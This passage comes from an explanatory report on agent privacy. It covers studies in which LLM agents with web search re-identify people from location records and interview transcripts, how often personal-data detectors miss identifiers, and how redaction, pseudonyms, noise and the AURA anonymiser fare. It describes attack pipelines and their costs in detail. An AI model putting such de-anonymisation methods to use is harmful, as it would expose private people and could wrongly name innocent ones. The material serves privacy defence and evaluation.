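Companies have since replaced all the models that Lermen, Ko and their colleagues used, so those results probably understate what the same attacks would achieve today. On 143 AgentDoxx interviews that at least one set-up had already solved, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, named 42% of the people when using web search. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named 95% at its highest reasoning setting. Part of the difference is presumably because GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model even when it was new.

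### Home and work addresses

Some of the data that agents read contains no names to redact. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, tested whether agents could name people from phone location records like those data brokers sell. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland, collected their home addresses and, where they had one, work addresses, and generated three weeks of artificial location records around those places. Unlike the studies of Hacker News users and interviewees, this one did not select people for being easy to find online.

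The attack has seven stages, each run by its own specialised agent. The early agents infer the person's home and workplace from the times of day and turn them into addresses. The next agent checks a public register for the number of households in the building, which in effect estimates the anonymity set. The attack continues unimpeded if the building is a single-family house, but can end there if it is a large apartment block. Later agents look for people connected with both addresses and seek independent confirmation before giving a name.

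The researchers searched the web themselves and found that 25 of the 43 volunteers were identifiable from public sources. The agents correctly named 18 volunteers, 72% of those 25 and 42% of all 43. For two more of the 25, they found the right household and so the right surname. In two of the failures, the agents had found the correct name but discarded it for lack of evidence, so a less cautious design would have scored higher. In 2007, a researcher using a free online phone directory could name only about 5% of 172 drivers from their location tracks.

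An attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes without supervision. Thees and colleagues did not time human investigators on the same task. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with professional investigators on the reverse problem, in which the attacker starts with a known person and looks for private facts. Both answered intrusive questions about the families, relationships and whereabouts of consenting volunteers, and the agents matched the professionals at one eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers who read the file an agent had compiled about them estimated that it represented a median of 30 hours of human work. If naming someone costs a few dollars and investigating them afterwards is also cheap, an attacker no longer needs a special reason to pick a particular tenant.

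The Swiss figures come from a small sample and one country's registers, and the researchers ran each case only once. Real location records would contain more noise, which would make addresses harder to determine. They would also include visits to clubs and events, which might make people easier to find.

### When most targets cannot be found

All 338 people in the Hacker News test were findable, because the researchers had chosen them for their LinkedIn pages. Anyone who ran the same agent on a random collection of accounts would include many people about whom the web has nothing useful, and for them any name the agent gives is wrong. Lermen and colleagues derive how precision changes with the share of targets who can be found:

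precision = πR / (πR + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who are findable and R is recall. M is the share of findable people for whom the agent gives a wrong name, and F is the share of unfindable people for whom it gives any name.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 targets are findable. With its recall from the Hacker News test, the agent would name 67 of them correctly. In that test, it gave wrong names to 25 of 338 people, or 7.4%. At that rate, it would give wrong names to 74 of the 1,000 targets, so only 67 of its 141 answers would be correct. Precision would fall from 90% to about 48%, even though the agent is just as capable.

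The uncertain quantity is F, which the Hacker News test could not measure. Lermen and colleagues see no reason for a well-calibrated attacker to guess wrongly more often on an average profile than on their test profiles. An agent should give no answer when a profile contains little information. But it may be more likely to name a lookalike when the right person cannot be found, because the right person is usually a better match than the lookalikes. The Swiss study included people who could not be found, and its agents gave a wrong name for one of 16, or about 6%. That is close to the 7.4% in the example, but one case among 16 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 30%.

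An attacker can recover much of the lost precision by accepting only matches with higher confidence. In the matching test, the setting with 99% precision gave a wrong answer for fewer than 1 target in 200 and still found 45.1% of the accounts. If those rates held for the 1,000 targets, the attacker would get 45 correct names and about 5 wrong ones, a precision of around 91%.

Lermen and colleagues make a bolder claim from their Reddit data, estimating that even if only 1 target in 10,000 had a match, the attack would find at least 9% of those matches at 90% precision. According to the formula, F would have to be about one in a million for this to hold. They measured F on only 5,000 unmatchable profiles, so the estimate must come from a threshold at which none of those profiles produced an answer. Zero out of 5,000 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 in 5,000. At that rate, an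 attacker with a million targets, 100 of them findable, would get 9 correct names and about 600 wrong ones, a precision below 2%. The experiment is too small to distinguish this from 90% precision.

Low precision means an attacker has to check each name, and it endangers the people wrongly named. Wen and Li examined cases in which the right person had appeared in an agent's search results but the agent settled on another answer. In 81.6% of these cases, the agent named a specific other person. If the landlord in the charity's case ran such an agent on a leaked summary, it might pick out a different nurse who plays in the same orchestra, and the landlord would then blame that nurse for somebody else's complaint.

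## How personal-data detectors work and how often they miss

Real detectors miss names, unlike the filter in the housing charity's example. The miss rate depends heavily on the text. A detector outputs a list of spans, each with a start, an end and a category such as "person" or "phone number". Developers build detectors in four main ways, and many products combine these methods.

### Patterns, recognisers, classifiers and language models

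The oldest method is to write a rule for each format. A regular expression, or regex, describes a sequence of characters, such as three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits for a US Social Security number. A rule can also require certain text nearby. In the résumé test described earlier, Yashwant and colleagues removed a ZIP code only if it followed a state abbreviation, and a date only if it followed words such as "Date of birth", so that years of employment were kept. Such rules are fast and easy to check, but they cannot find names, which have no fixed format. The researchers' system already had the name of each résumé's owner, so it could partly make up for this by searching the text for that name and its parts.

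A named-entity recogniser is a model trained on a large body of text, often news, in which people have labelled the persons, places and organisations. It learns to predict those labels from each word and its neighbours. Presidio, a widely used open-source tool from Microsoft, combines this method with pattern matching. By default, a recogniser from the software library spaCy finds names and places, while Presidio's own patterns find email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers. Presidio can also run a checksum test, which rejects card numbers that cannot be valid.

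Privacy Filter, which OpenAI (2026) released in April 2026, is a token classifier, meaning that it labels each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. OpenAI built it by retraining a small language model that predicted the next token, so that it instead labels every token using the words on both sides. It has 33 labels, one for ordinary text and four for each of eight categories. The four labels mark the beginning, middle and end of a span, and a span of one token. A final step picks the highest-scoring valid sequence of labels, so that, for example, no span ends before it begins. Developers can adjust this step to mark more text, which raises recall and lowers precision, but they cannot add a category without training the model further.

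Developers can also ask a general language model to detect personal data. They list the categories in the prompt, and the model returns either the matching spans or the whole text with placeholders in it. Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025), in *PRvL*, favour this method because it adapts to new kinds of text, whereas a pattern for US phone numbers doesn't match British ones. A language model can also tell from context whether "Jordan" is a person or a country. However, it is slow. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) reports about 10 words a second for a model with 70 billion parameters, compared with about 4,900 for Presidio. Unless the model runs on the developer's own machines, the developer also has to send the unredacted text elsewhere.

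### The categories and the 18 HIPAA identifiers

Each detector finds only the categories its developers chose. A common reference list for these categories comes from the Safe Harbor rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The rule lets a hospital treat records as de-identified if it removes 18 types of identifier and meets one further condition.

| Safe Harbor identifiers | Presidio's main categories | Privacy Filter's categories |
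|---|---|---|
| 1. Names | Person | Private person |
| 2. Places smaller than a state, including most of the ZIP code | Location | Private address |
| 3. Dates more exact than the year, and ages over 89 | Date and time | Private date |
| 4–6. Phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses | Phone number, email address | Private phone, private email |
| 7–11. Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers | Social Security, card and bank account numbers | Account number |
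| 12–13. Vehicle and device identifiers | None | None |
| 14–15. Web and IP addresses | Web address, IP address | Private URL |
| 16–17. Biometric identifiers, full-face photographs | None | None |
| 18. Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code | None | None |

Privacy Filter's eighth category, "secret", covers passwords and access keys, which are not on the HIPAA list.

Categories with similar names can differ in scope. Presidio detects place names, but Yashwant and colleagues found that it has no built-in recogniser for US street addresses or ZIP codes. OpenAI's definition of a private date for Privacy Filter is a date of birth or another date that identifies a private person, while Safe Harbor covers every date tied to the patient, including an ordinary admission date. A hospital that relied on Privacy Filter's default settings could therefore break the rule even if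 the model made no mistakes by its own definition.

### Recall and precision on different texts

A detector's recall and precision count pieces of personal data, not people. Researchers often combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

OpenAI measured 98.0% recall and 94.0% precision for Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k, a collection of synthetic texts in six languages that it had not used for training. Those figures count tokens. When OpenAI counted whole spans, F1 fell from 0.960 to 0.926, partly because the model masked only part of some names. Recall by language ranged from 94% for Dutch to 97% for French. The results by language evidently count spans too, since their F1 scores average to 0.926.

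OpenAI also tested short English examples with and without a clue to what the value was. Recall was 86% when a phrase such as "this is my home landline number" came first, and 58% when the value stood alone. For phone numbers, recall fell from 92% to 32%. Agents often face the harder case because tools often return bare values, such as one row of a database. In a related test, recall fell as OpenAI moved the clue further ahead of the value. A filter that runs separately on each tool result cannot use a clue that is in a different result.

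Two studies that compared several designs show how much the choice of text matters. Yashwant and colleagues used 100 synthetic résumés. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI...* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) used 100 real notes from a children's cancer service in Houston. Trained staff had labelled 5,322 identifiers in those notes.

| Detector | Text | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
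| Patterns and known-name search | Résumés | 88.9% | No business terms lost |
| Presidio, or spaCy with patterns | Résumés | 100% | No business terms lost |
| Patterns alone | Cancer notes | 57.4% | 96.4% |
| spaCy with patterns | Cancer notes | 77.3% | 34.4% |
| OpenMed, a medical token classifier | Cancer notes | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model | Cancer notes | 96.0% | 88.3% |

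Combining spaCy with patterns gave a perfect result on the résumés, but on the cancer notes it missed almost a quarter of the identifiers, and about two-thirds of what it removed was not personal data. The two studies used different patterns and categories, which accounts for some of the gap. The résumés were also easy, since they averaged 523 characters, shared one layout and drew on ten first names, ten surnames and five referees. The cancer notes averaged about 10,000 characters and were full of abbreviations. Yashwant and colleagues warn against reading their 100% result on the résumés as a general one.

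*RedactionBench* covers a wider range of documents, from tax forms to server logs. About half of its 200 documents are real. Its score penalises needless redaction as well as missed items. If a document has ten items that must be redacted, and a tool removes eight of them plus two harmless pieces of text, the score is 8 / (10 + 2), or 0.67. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.71, but because the score also counts needless redaction, this does not mean that it missed 29% of the identifiers. Privacy Filter averaged 0.58, with 0.78 on legal documents and 0.23 on logs.

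The researchers also gave 85 people some of the same documents. The participants removed 89% of the items that the benchmark treats as always sensitive, so they also missed about one in ten. They were divided on items whose sensitivity depends on context, removing 48%. On the 48 documents that both the participants and the models handled, the participants' majority choices scored 0.77, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and Privacy Filter scored 0.64. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both of the large models, so newer ones may well do better.

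### When the reference labels are incomplete

All these figures depend on the personal data being labelled correctly. In the Houston study, the language models removed 414 items that the annotators had not labelled, and the scoring counted each as a false alarm. An expert checked 49 of them and found that all were real identifiers, mostly local ones such as abbreviations for the hospital, building names and codes for operating rooms. People outside the hospital may not recognise these, and staff may be too used to them to notice.

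Incomplete labels distort recall too, because an identifier that nobody labelled cannot count as a miss. Palacios and colleagues added 227 labels to the ten notes where the models and annotators had disagreed most. With a standard instruction based on the HIPAA list, Sonnet 4.6's recall on those notes fell from 97% to 85%. An instruction that also named the hospital's own kinds of identifier raised it to 98%. The size of the drop does not apply to all 100 notes, because these ten were the worst cases and the models' output had pointed to the missing labels. But a published recall of 97% may be that high partly because annotators overlooked some identifiers.

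OpenAI's correction of PII-Masking-300k has a related weakness. Its reviewers looked at spans that Privacy Filter had marked and the dataset had not, and judged about 10,000 of them to be personal data that the dataset should have labelled. This raised Privacy Filter's measured precision to 96.8%, but the review could not find personal data that both the model and the dataset had missed.

### Why scores fall on other text

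Datasets disagree about what counts as personal data, so a detector can lose points for following a different definition. *PIIBench* (2026) merged ten public datasets with a combined 48 categories and tested eight published detectors on them. All eight scored below 0.14 in F1, chiefly because each covered only a small part of the list. On a corrected version of the benchmark, *Fine-Tuning Over Architectural Complexity* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.65 for a model trained on the benchmark's own data and 0.17 for the best published system. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) scored the same detectors on the same examples under two sets of labels to isolate the effect of definitions. Its own detector found 95% of driver's licence numbers under the paper's labels and 60% under the original ones.

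The same problem affects SPY, a dataset of synthetic medical and legal questions on which Privacy Filter's F1 was only 0.545. SPY labels only the personal data of whoever asks the question, so masking a relative's name counts as an error. After OpenAI trained the model on a tenth of SPY's training data, F1 rose to 0.962. Some of that gain comes from learning SPY's labeling convention, which would not improve anyone's privacy.

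Detectors can also miss more when the writing is messy. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) compared detection in clean sentences and in text with run-on sentences, abbreviations, typos and mixed languages. Presidio found every Social Security number and IP address in both. Its recall for names fell only from 97% to 95% on the messy text, but its recall for places fell from 73% to 46%. A small language model labelled many card numbers as Social Security numbers, and its output was unreadable for 2.5% of the messy texts, so a filter built on it would have redacted nothing in them.

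Detectors also miss more names and addresses from countries not covered in their training data. Zambare and colleagues trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to find identifiers in US hospital notes, and its recall was 99%. When they filled the notes with identifiers from five other language settings, including Mandarin, Spanish and Bengali, recall fell to between 75% and 83%. The 99% was probably inflated, since the same software had generated the US identifiers in both the training and the test notes. Training on several naming traditions brought recall to at least 98%, even for a tradition left out of the training data. Variety in the training text therefore appears to matter more than whether the text is real. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) supports this, since its detector was trained only on synthetic text yet scored best among those tested on real legal and medical documents.

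The evidence on other alphabets conflicts. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the model on 32 benchmarks and found F1 scores of 0.04 for Arabic script and 0.03 for Cyrillic. OpenAI reports recall of 86% for Arabic and 89% for Russian. Uppala counted only personal names in news and encyclopedia sentences, and the model found just 28% of those names even in English. Many of them presumably belong to public figures, whom Privacy Filter is supposed to leave alone. OpenAI used synthetic sentences it had written for the purpose. A charity that receives complaints in Arabic would have to test the model on its own mail.

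### Twenty mentions of one name

A tenant's name may occur in every case note, email and calendar entry that the assistant opens. If a detector finds each mention with 98% probability and the mentions are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of 20 is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. For 100 mentions, the chance is 87%. However, Privacy Filter's 98% is measured per token. At 96%, close to its average recall for whole spans, the chance of missing at least one of 20 mentions is 56%.

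One missed identifier is often enough to undo the rest of the redaction. If a detector replaces every mention of a name with PERSON_1 except one in an email, anyone who reads that email alongside the redacted text can usually work out who PERSON_1 is.

Misses are not independent in practice, because a detector tends to fail repeatedly on the same kind of name. When Yashwant and colleagues ran patterns without a recogniser, the patterns missed the names of all 100 referees and caught everything else. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions. A detector that misses such a name in the first email is likely to miss it in the twentieth too.

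For a given average recall, this correlation makes a session less likely to contain a miss, but concentrates the misses on fewer people. Suppose a detector always finds 96% of names and finds the other 4% only half the time. Its average recall is still 98%, but the chance of missing at least one of 20 mentions of a name falls from 33% to about 4%. For people with one of those difficult names, though, a miss is almost certain, and on average 10 of their 20 mentions stay in the text. The tenant in the charity's case arrived from abroad this year, so is more likely than most to have such a name.

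Adding a second detector helps less than it would if detectors made independent errors, because they often miss the same items. In the Houston study, a fifth of the misses were shared by all four of the best language models, and these were mostly ambiguous partial dates and local identifiers. Searching for a known name helps more, because it finds every exact mention, however unusual the name. The charity could search for the tenant's name this way, but it would miss misspellings and the names of neighbours who appear in the notes.

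### What false alarms cost the task

A detector can reach 100% recall by flagging everything, so recall is only informative alongside the number of false alarms. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* therefore compares recall with each detector set to wrongly flag at most 0.25% of ordinary chats. At that setting, the paper's detector found 99% of the card numbers in one dataset, and a detector from NVIDIA found 71%.

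In the cancer notes, spaCy combined with patterns raised 7,832 false alarms, about 78 per note, because spaCy mistook medicines, diagnoses and body parts for names that had to be redacted. Most redaction tools preserve clinical meaning better than this suggests. Zambare and colleagues used a language model to judge whether redaction had changed the clinical content of each sentence, and nearly every tool scored 98% or 99%. Presidio scored 89%, with a precision of 61%.

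A false alarm can spoil a task. In the example OpenAI published with Privacy Filter, the filter masks the launch date in an email about a product launch on 18 September 2026, labelling it a private date. The date identifies no private person, so by OpenAI's own definition the filter should have kept it. An assistant that received the redacted email could not say when the product launches. Similarly, if the charity's filter masked the date of the inspection, the assistant could not put it in the letter, and if it masked the city, a search for the local noise rules would fail.

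Developers can reduce false alarms without giving up much recall. Palacios and colleagues included examples of text to leave alone in their instruction to seven models, and precision rose by an average of five percentage points. Sonnet 4.6's recall fell only from 97.5% to 96.9%. The researchers wrote the examples after studying errors on the same notes they tested on, so the gain on new notes would probably be smaller.

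### What a perfect detector leaves in

A detector that found every identifier on its list would still leave most quasi-identifiers in the text. Neither Presidio's main categories nor Privacy Filter's include occupation, working hours or hobbies, and OpenAI trained Privacy Filter to keep context that is not strongly tied to a person. *RedactionBench* assumes an adversary who cannot gather information from other sources, which rules out the searches that agents used to identify the Anthropic interviewees. Some private facts are only implied, so a detector has no span of text to mark. *REDACT* (2026), a test with 51 categories in 25 languages, found that rule-based detectors did especially badly on personal data that the text does not state word for word. The best model it tested reached an F1 of 0.64.

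The last category in the Safe Harbor rule covers any other unique characteristic. The rule also requires that the hospital not know that the remaining information could identify the patient, alone or in combination with other information. A detector cannot check that condition by matching categories. Palacios and colleagues cite hospital records from Washington State that contained no names or addresses but listed the hospital, the diagnosis and the doctor. A researcher matched 35 of 81 patients named in news reports to their records.

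If the charity applied all 18 categories perfectly to the tenant's complaint, it would remove the name and the city. The rule permits years, so "arrived from abroad this year" could stay. The night shifts and the orchestra could stay too. By the earlier estimate, about six people in a country of 60 million would match the remaining details.

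## What remains after deleting, replacing or rewriting

A detector only marks spans of text, and the filter then has to put something in their place. Developers choose among six main treatments. Suppose one of the housing charity's emails contains the sentence "Maria, a hospital nurse, cannot sleep during the day."

| Treatment | What the sentence might become |
|---|---|
| Deletion | ", a hospital nurse, cannot sleep during the day" |
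| Category label | "PERSON, a hospital nurse, cannot sleep during the day" |
| Consistent pseudonym | "PERSON_1, a hospital nurse, cannot sleep during the day", with PERSON_1 for Maria in every other text too |
| Generalisation | "A tenant, a health worker, cannot sleep during the day" |
| Rewriting | "Daytime noise keeps a tenant who works at night awake" |
| Calibrated noise | "Marta, a ward clerk, cannot rest during the week" |

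In the first three rows, an ordinary detector has marked only the name. Generalisation and rewriting can also hide the job, but only if something has marked the job as a risk. Noise randomly swaps words for similar ones, whether or not the original words are risky.

### Guessing the deleted words

Readers can still infer things about deleted words from the surrounding text. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, measured how many deleted spans a language model can fill back in. They used 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which annotators had marked the personal details. For each gap, a search program fetches relevant passages from a collection of background documents, and a small language model proposes a value. That value is written into the judgment before the attack moves to the next gap, so a correct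 guess can help with later ones and a wrong guess can lead to more errors. The researchers therefore also ran the attack in several orders and chose the value with the highest total probability across the runs.

| Share of deleted spans recovered exactly | Attacker has summaries, reports and articles | Attacker has the original judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, top to bottom | 10.5% | 44.7% |
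| Ordinary model, vote over several orders | 14.5% | 48.7% |
| Reasoning model, top to bottom | 12.9% | 51.3% |
| Reasoning model, vote over several orders | 15.3% | 57.2% |

Names are hard to guess without a copy of the source. In the last row, the attacker with only general documents recovered 6.6% of direct identifiers but 16.2% of quasi-identifiers. The attacker with the original judgments recovered 81.5% and 55.2%. These are shares of spans, so they don't show how many people an attacker could name. Charpentier and Lison tested only 4-billion-parameter models from one family, and larger models would probably recover more. If the charity's filter deleted the name of the city, a reader could often restore it from a tram line or a local by-law mentioned in the same email.

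### Pseudonyms as join keys

A consistent pseudonym lets the charity's assistant find the same tenant in several tools. The assistant reads about PERSON_1 in the case notes and asks the calendar for PERSON_1's inspection. The filter puts the real name into the request and changes it back to PERSON_1 in the calendar's reply, so the assistant can put the right date in the letter without seeing the name. But PERSON_1 now works as a join key, a value that lets a reader combine records from different sources. The model company, or anyone who obtains the logs, can collect the tenant's details by searching for PERSON_1.

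If the filter instead creates a new label at each step, the case notes might describe PERSON_K4, the calendar might list inspections for PERSON_B9 and PERSON_T2, and the email might come from PERSON_M7. Neither an outsider nor the assistant can then join the records by label, so the assistant cannot tell whose inspection has moved and cannot finish the letter.

*Pseudonymisation Techniques and Best Practices* (2019), a report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes the same trade-off for databases. Using a different pseudonym at every occurrence protects data best but prevents any comparison between databases, while using a fixed one keeps the data useful but makes records linkable. European Law Blog's *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation* raises the same objection to treating pseudonyms purely as a protection.

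The charity could compromise by keeping one pseudonym for a whole session and issuing a new one for the next. Nobody could then gather a year of sessions by searching for PERSON_1. Someone could still link the sessions through their details, since by the earlier estimates only two or three people in the city are both night-shift hospital nurses and amateur orchestra players. Using new labels at each step has the same weakness wherever two texts share a rare detail.

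Carelessly assigned placeholders can merge records about different people. In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) built a program that gives the same value the same placeholder within one request. It holds the table of real values only in memory and discards it afterwards, because they considered a table saved on disk a worse leak than the one they were trying to prevent. But if a developer ran such a filter separately on each tool result, the numbering would restart each time. PERSON_1 might be the tenant in the case notes and the building inspector in the calendar, and the assistant would treat them as one person. This would break ENISA's basic requirement for any pseudonym scheme, that two identifiers never share a pseudonym.

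The table of real values needs protection, and the placeholders themselves must be hard to trace back to those values. A hash function turns a name into a fixed string that nobody can reverse directly, but anyone with a list of hospital staff can hash every name on it and look for a match. Random placeholders avoid this. In the design of Yashwant and colleagues, the model company, the logs and the trace store all receive placeholders, and the service can map them back if its output needs the real values. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) describes tools that keep the table on the user's own machine. These tools depend on the model to copy each placeholder correctly into its answer, so the researchers test whether placeholders come back intact and count any that the model invents.

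### What placeholders cost the answer

Agyemang and colleagues had a small language model (4 billion parameters) answer 50 prompts full of personal details, with and without redaction. The same model then judged which answer served the user better, and it preferred the answer to the unredacted prompt 78% of the time. On 50 prompts containing passwords and access keys, the figure was 80%. A model from a different family judged the answers to 20 of the personal prompts and preferred the unredacted version 75% of the time. The researchers call the loss in quality modest, but one would expect an even split if redaction caused no loss. The test doesn't measure how much worse the redacted answers were, and a stronger model might handle placeholders better.

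Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026), in *Redakto*, found that redaction caused almost no loss of performance on a different kind of task. They trained classifiers to predict from court documents whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, then tested them on redacted versions. The documents contained 86 private details on average. The best classifier scored 0.86 on the originals, 0.86 when category labels replaced the details, 0.85 with random strings and 0.84 with a row of identical letters. The two results are compatible, because a classifier can predict a violation without the applicant's identity. The charity's assistant could sort redacted complaints into noise, damp and rent with little loss of accuracy, but a letter about one tenant's inspection depends on the details of that inspection.

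Jathanna replaces each real value with a realistic false one to keep the text coherent, and restores the originals before the user sees the answer. The model company receives a plausible name instead of a placeholder such as PERSON_1, and the stored conversation contains only the false values. If the filter uses the same false name throughout the session, that name can be used to link details about the person just as well as a numbered placeholder.

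### Making details vaguer, or false

Generalisation can protect the details that name filters leave in. Suppose the filter changes "hospital nurse on permanent nights" to "night worker", "arrived from abroad this year" to "new to the city", and "plays in an amateur orchestra" to "has a weekly evening commitment". If 1 resident in 20, 1 in 10 and 1 in 4 fit these descriptions, and the three are independent, about 625 people in the city match all of them. With the original details, the expected number of other matches was 0.05. The letter to the landlord is nearly as useful, since it only has to explain that the tenant sleeps during the day.

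A vague answer can invite a further question, however. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Say Something Else*, tested 792 situations in which an agent writes on behalf of a user with something to hide, such as an employee who needs time off for a job interview elsewhere. Seven models left the private fact out, made it vaguer or replaced it with a plausible false one. A simulated recipient then asked two ordinary follow-up questions, and another model tried to guess the secret from the conversation. The follow-ups raised the share of secrets guessed exactly by 11.8 percentage points for vague replies, 8.3 for omissions and 3.9 for false replacements. A vague reply narrows down what the sender might be hiding and shows that something is missing. The charity's volunteers can likewise ask the assistant what kind of health worker the tenant is.

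Xiao and colleagues favour false replacements, which kept 98.5% of the usefulness of an unprotected reply, compared with 86.6% for omission. But omission leaked less than replacement over the full conversation with all seven models, so the advantage of replacement is usefulness. The choice of treatment explained only 1.0% of the variation in their combined score, while differences between situations explained 98.4%. A false replacement also deceives the recipient. The charity can reasonably send a model company a false job title that its own software will correct afterwards, but it cannot give a landlord a false job title for a tenant.

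### Rewriting against an agent that can search

Wen and Li tried several treatments on 143 AgentDoxx interviews, sampled from those that at least one attacker had already solved. They gave each version to 12 set-ups, 11 of which had web search.

| Treatment | Characters changed | Interviewees identified, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks names, places and similar items | 0.42% | 62.0% |
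| Presidio, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Paraphrasing of spans chosen by a trained model | 0.91% | 48.4% |
| Deletion of spans chosen by a trained model | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| False values in place of true details | 0.85% | 34.2% |

Presidio changed very little text because the identifying parts were ordinary phrases, such as a role combined with a project and a period of time. After it had run, the strongest attacker still identified 85.3% of the people. The trained model in the table used records of earlier attacks, including the attackers' search queries, to learn which phrases had helped them. Deleting the phrases it chose protected people better than paraphrasing those phrases did.

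False values worked about as well as deletion, and they stopped all 12 set-ups on 44 of the interviews. Several attackers noticed the contradictions but attributed them to transcription errors and kept the candidate that the remaining facts supported. The Netflix algorithm similarly tolerated wrong ratings. Wen and Li also needed a list of each person's true attributes to know what to falsify, and the edited text was no longer accurate.

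Rewording alone hides little from a reader who searches by meaning. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) describes a method in which a language model rewords listed phrases until the original wording is gone, while keeping as much of the overall meaning as possible. This prevents a search for the exact phrase from working, but an agent can search for the facts in its own words. Agyemang and colleagues tested 20 texts that identified people through roles and relationships instead of names. A judge model given the right answers decided that 95% of the texts still pointed to the same person or organisation after redaction, and all of them did after rephrasing. This tests whether the description survives, so a stranger without the answers would do worse. The researchers say the relationships were the content of the prompts, so removing them would have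 made the prompts useless. The charity has the same problem with the night shifts.

Calibrated noise can provide a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. For single words, it means that any output word is at most e^ε times as likely to be produced from one original word as from another, so a small ε means the output reveals little about the original. The guarantee weakens as more words describe the same person, and ε values are not comparable between programs. Agyemang and colleagues swap each eligible word with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), or about 1.8% at their default of ε = 4. This added almost nothing to the protection from redaction because the swaps rarely changed the words that mattered. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, 2025) found that differential privacy reduced the leakage from medical text but made the text much less useful. Without differential privacy, a commercial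 removal tool from Microsoft's Azure left 74% of the information unprotected.

### AURA: masking, then reconstructing

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of these treatments, using transcripts of interviews with real people. The researchers ran an agent with web search on all 1,250 Anthropic interviews and kept the 53 transcripts for which it found verifiable evidence identifying the interviewee or a small group they belonged to, such as one paper's co-authors. They then treated the 53 transcripts in several ways and gave the results to three attackers with web search: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash.

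Their own system, AURA, separates the decision about which text is risky from the decision about what to write instead. It works in three phases:

1. **Choosing the scope.** AURA starts from eight fixed attributes: age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. An agent with web search then tries to identify the interviewee from the original transcript. A model turns the clues that helped into further categories for that transcript, such as research area, software used or career stage. AURA also records what a researcher would want to keep.
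2. **Masking.** A model guesses the interviewee's attributes from the text and rewrites the text to prevent those guesses. It repeats this for up to five rounds, or until it can infer nothing more. The program compares the result with the original and replaces every span that changed with a numbered gap.
3. **Reconstructing.** A model writes four alternative sets of fillings for the gaps and leaves everything else as it was. AURA rejects versions that are still too specific on more than two of five points, then picks the one that reveals least about the interviewee. It considers the information lost only to break ties. If every version is too specific, it takes the least specific.

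AURA runs the web-search attack only once because repeating it in every round would take too many resources. After that, it uses guesses from the text, which require fewer. In an invented example from the paper, a speaker runs a small prepared-food business and teaches workshops at a neighbourhood kitchen shop. AURA's version describes a caterer who teaches cooking sessions. An earlier anonymiser, which repeatedly rewrites the whole text to block a model's guesses, keeps only that the person works "in services".

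To measure how much information survived, the researchers listed 340 facts about who the interviewees were and 732 facts about how they used AI. They paired the two kinds within each transcript, which gave 4,758 pairs. A pair counts as kept only if a judge model can recover both facts, so if one fact about a person's job is lost, every pair that includes it is lost too.

| Treatment | Re-identified out of 53, lowest to highest of three attackers | Fact pairs kept |
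|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite with a short instruction | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier anonymiser | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight fixed attributes | 3–14 | 72.7–74.7% |
| AURA, eight attributes plus the transcript's own | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Strong noise (ε = 10) | 0 | 0% |
| Weak noise (ε = 140) | 4–10 | 59.3% |

Strong noise protected everyone because it destroyed the text, producing phrases such as "conflicting or interruptor revelation transform". With weaker noise, some people became identifiable again, and the text still kept less of the original than AURA's output did. A single rewrite with detailed instructions exposed about twice as many people as one with a short instruction, probably because the detailed instructions included keeping as much of the transcript as possible.

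AURA's adaptive versions, which add the transcript's own categories, kept 96% to 98% of the facts about how people used AI, but only 70% to 75% of the facts about who they were. One would expect this if the identifying clues were mainly in people's backgrounds. This loss may be acceptable for a study of how people use AI. A charity that needs the tenant's circumstances to settle a complaint would lose more of the information it needs.

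### Which details count as risky

AURA's protection came mainly from masking the categories that the web-search agent had found. With the same eight attributes and the same underlying model, GPT-4.1, AURA exposed an average of 10.7 of the 53 people and the earlier anonymiser exposed an average of 11. Reconstructing the gaps therefore did little for privacy, though it kept 6.4 percentage points more of the fact pairs. When AURA also masked those categories, the average fell to 3.3. With two open Qwen models, the fall was smaller, from between 6 and 7 people to just under 4.

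A fixed list of attributes misses whatever makes a particular person unusual. None of the eight attributes covers a scientist's combination of methods or the software named in a project, and these were enough to lead an agent to a publication. K-anonymity has the same weakness. AURA's agent finds such details by attacking the text first.

That step would itself disclose details of the complaint to outsiders who the charity doesn't want to see them. An agent that tries to identify the tenant from the unredacted complaint sends those details to a search provider, and to a model company too unless the charity runs the model itself. Li and colleagues tested the Qwen models because organisations can run them on their own machines, but the searches still go out over the web.

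### How far the AURA results extend

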